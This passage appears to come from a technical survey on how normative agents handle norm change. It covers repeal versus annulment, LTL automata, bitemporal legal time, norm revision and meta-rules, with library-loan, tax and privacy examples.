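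When a norm is withdrawn, the effects it has already had may or may not stand. For example, if a library repeals its rule on returning loans while a reader still has a book at home, the reader may or may not still have to return it. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) distinguishes two legal operations. *Abrogation*, or repeal, usually applies only from then on and leaves the norm's past effects in place. *Annulment* removes the norm and all its effects, including past ones. Legal systems differ in their terms, and some repeals do block some past effects.

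Between the two lies an operation that ends pending duties but leaves past violations alone, as cancelling a repeater does. The loan norm, G(borrow → (¬due U return)), shows how the three differ. Its automaton has three positions: no loan, on loan and violated. A reader borrows a book at step 1, it is due at step 4, and the reader keeps it:

| Operation | Effect on the automaton | Norm withdrawn at step 3 | Norm withdrawn at step 5 |
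|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Keeps its position but ignores new loans | The reader must still return the book by step 4 | The violation stands |
| Cancellation | Goes back to "no loan" | The reader owes nothing | The violation stands |
| Annulment | Reads the history again as if the norm had never applied | The reader owes nothing | The violation disappears |

A designer can prepare for repeal and annulment by adding a proposition to the trigger:

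G((borrow ∧ in_force) → (¬due U return))

To repeal the norm, the library makes in_force false from now on. The book borrowed at step 1 is still owed, because in_force was true then. To annul the norm, the library makes in_force false from some earlier step and runs the automaton over the recorded trace again. Annulling it from step 2 releases a reader who borrowed at step 2 but not one who borrowed at step 1.

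After a repeal at step 5, the automaton is stuck in the "violated" state. If the program leaves the automaton in the product with the world model, all policies tie because of a norm that no longer exists. The program should record the violation elsewhere and remove the automaton as soon as no duty is pending.

Erasing a past violation often makes no difference to an agent's next plan, since every plan it can still choose has the same past. Erasing it does matter if penalties rise with each repetition, as Shams and colleagues suggest, or if another norm depends on the violation.

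### Undoing the consequences

Suppose the library has four rules:

1. Whoever borrows a book must return it by the due date.
2. Whoever owes a book and misses the date owes a fine.
3. Whoever owes a fine loses borrowing rights.
4. Whoever damages a book loses borrowing rights.

If the library repeals rule 1 after a reader returns a damaged book late, the duty, the fine and the loss of borrowing rights all stand. If it annuls the rule instead, the duty and the fine disappear, but the reader still cannot borrow, because rule 4 independently supports that conclusion.

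Governatori and Rotolo work through an example with this structure in the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, using letters in place of the library's rules. Emptying rule 1 is not enough for an annulment, because the fine came from rule 2, which is still valid and whose conditions held at the time. Their method therefore adds rules that mark every conclusion that depended on rule 1 as annulled, and others that protect any conclusion with independent support. In this small example, an annulment adds eight rules, compared with one for a repeal.

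The method changes only the rules, not the facts. If the reader has already paid the fine, annulment cancels the debt but does not undo the payment, so the library needs another norm to require a refund.

Some withdrawals fit neither pattern. Governatori and Rotolo imagine that in 2006 the law counts anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy and gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals that definition, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Someone who earns 4,000 euros should perhaps keep the house, but should not still count as needy in 2007, because they would then also receive medical aid. Whoever withdraws a norm may therefore have to specify which of its effects to keep, in this case the indirect effect (the housing) but not the direct one (the status "needy").

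### Two timelines

Deleting a rule and recomputing every conclusion is closer to annulling the rule than to repealing it. Without rule 1, nothing supports the duty to return the book, so both the duty and the fine disappear.

Belief revision, the standard theory of how to give up a belief, works on conclusions rather than rules, so correcting the evidence in one case can wrongly change the law. Take the tax rule "people with a high income pay the top rate" and a taxpayer believed to have a high income. If a program gives up the conclusion that this person's income is high and rebuilds the rules from the remaining conclusions, it gets a rule that the top rate applies regardless of income.

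Governatori and Rotolo conclude that a norm needs one time for when it is in force and another for the version of the legal system that contains it. A retroactive change leaves the past version intact and adds a new version in which the past looks different. In their tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for incomes above $100,000, and on 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. An employee over the threshold faces 50% when judged from 20 January, but 30% when judged from any day after the change.

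Database designers make a similar distinction. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on retrieving legal texts, calls legal knowledge *bitemporal* because it has a valid time, when a norm has legal effect, and a transaction time, when the official system recorded it. An agent's log needs to include both times. Suppose a delivery robot crosses town at step 3 to return a book, and the library annuls the loan rule at step 5. An auditor who had only the latest norms would find no reason for the trip.

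Two timelines may not always be necessary. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) revises the earlier view and argues that, under some restrictions, changing the rules in a single rule base can capture significant aspects of repeal, annulment and exceptions. *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective* (Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues, 2012) proposes a norm monitor that supports four operations while agents are running: repeal, annulment, adding a norm with retroactive effect, and adding one without it.

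### Rewriting norms or leaving them in place

Someone could also settle Karli's conflicts by editing her norms. After statement 3, the edited norm would be "Do not share my medical records, except prescriptions with my husband and health conditions with my children." A planner can use this norm directly, without working out which norm prevails.

An editor can sometimes tell what a change does from the wording alone. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a norm is *relaxed* if, for example, it is given a stricter condition, so that it applies on fewer paths, or a less strict obligation, so that fewer paths violate it. Changing the condition of the loan norm from "borrow" to "borrow ∧ ¬staff" relaxes it in the first way. If every edit relaxes a norm, the whole set is relaxed too. But if some edits relax norms and others tighten them, the editor has to compare the paths that the old and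 new sets allow.

The editor also has to find conflicts between norms. Santos, Zahn and colleagues report in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* that every detection method they reviewed handles only conflicts between two norms. If three norms each require a different one-hour errand within the next two hours, any two can be satisfied but not all three, so comparing pairs would miss the conflict.

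Rewriting also loses information. After statement 4, the editor removes both exceptions. If Karli then says that statement 4 was a mistake, the exceptions can't be recovered from the edited norm. Olson and colleagues prefer to keep every statement and infer which one prevails, partly because this avoids having to track edits. Their method has no operation for withdrawing a statement, but if the agent ignored frame 4, the permissions in statements 2 and 3 would apply again.

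Another option is to keep the rules fixed and change only their priorities, as in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012). Governatori and Rotolo give the example of water restrictions in South East Queensland in 2007. One rule forbids watering gardens, another permits it at odd-numbered houses, and a third permits it at even-numbered ones. On Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, the rule for odd-numbered houses overrides the ban, and on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays, the rule for even-numbered houses does. On Mondays, the ban prevails for everyone.

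An agent that plans in LTL can combine the two approaches. The statements stay in place, and each time one is added, a program derives a new formula from them, as Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm does from defeasible rules.

### Norms about norms

A repeal results from a rule. Governatori and Rotolo represent such rules as *meta-rules*, whose conclusion is another rule rather than a fact. For example, a library could have the meta-rule "if the building closes for repairs, the loan rule is void from that day." Their logic also allows rules that no meta-rule can change, like entrenched clauses in a constitution.

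A meta-rule changes the norms automatically. A law can also require a lower authority to adopt certain norms, but the authority may not comply. *Governing Governance* (2017) presented a framework for analysing such arrangements and reported no work that extended temporal defeasible deontic logic to this kind of norm.

The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni can express it. Write F p for "p is forbidden", which in this logic has nothing to do with "eventually", and O(p | q) for "p is obligatory given q". Their example is:

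O(F smoking | F drinking)

A norm can require another norm, for example that smoking ought to be forbidden wherever drinking is forbidden. If drinking is forbidden, the logic derives O(F smoking), a duty to have a smoking ban, but it does not derive the ban itself. If no ban exists, someone who smokes there violates nothing, but whoever makes the rules violates the duty to have a ban. The agent can be that rule-maker, because its decisions may include which norms to put in force.

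The logic can also make one prohibition depend directly on another, as Section 3 of the fictional Privacy Act does. With A for collecting personal information, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information, two norms are enough:

- F(A | ¬C): without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden.
- F(D | F A): if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.

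A company that collects both without a court order violates both norms, as the lawyers said. If parliament accepts consent (E) in place of a court order (C), ¬C in the first norm becomes ¬C ∧ ¬E and the second norm stays the same. This is one change, whereas the LTL version needed six.

When norms conflict, Engesser and Ciabattoni keep both in force and give the more specific one a higher weight. Unlike with an exception, an agent that rightly follows a specific duty against a general prohibition still has a violation of the prohibition on its record. A permission cannot override a prohibition in this way, because nobody can violate a permission and it therefore has no weight. An agent with Karli's first two statements would never tell her husband anything. To give her permission effect, one has to rewrite the prohibition and include the permission in its condition.

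The logic has no temporal operators, so it cannot express when a norm is repealed or that a duty continues after its source is gone. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement their method for finding the best decision.
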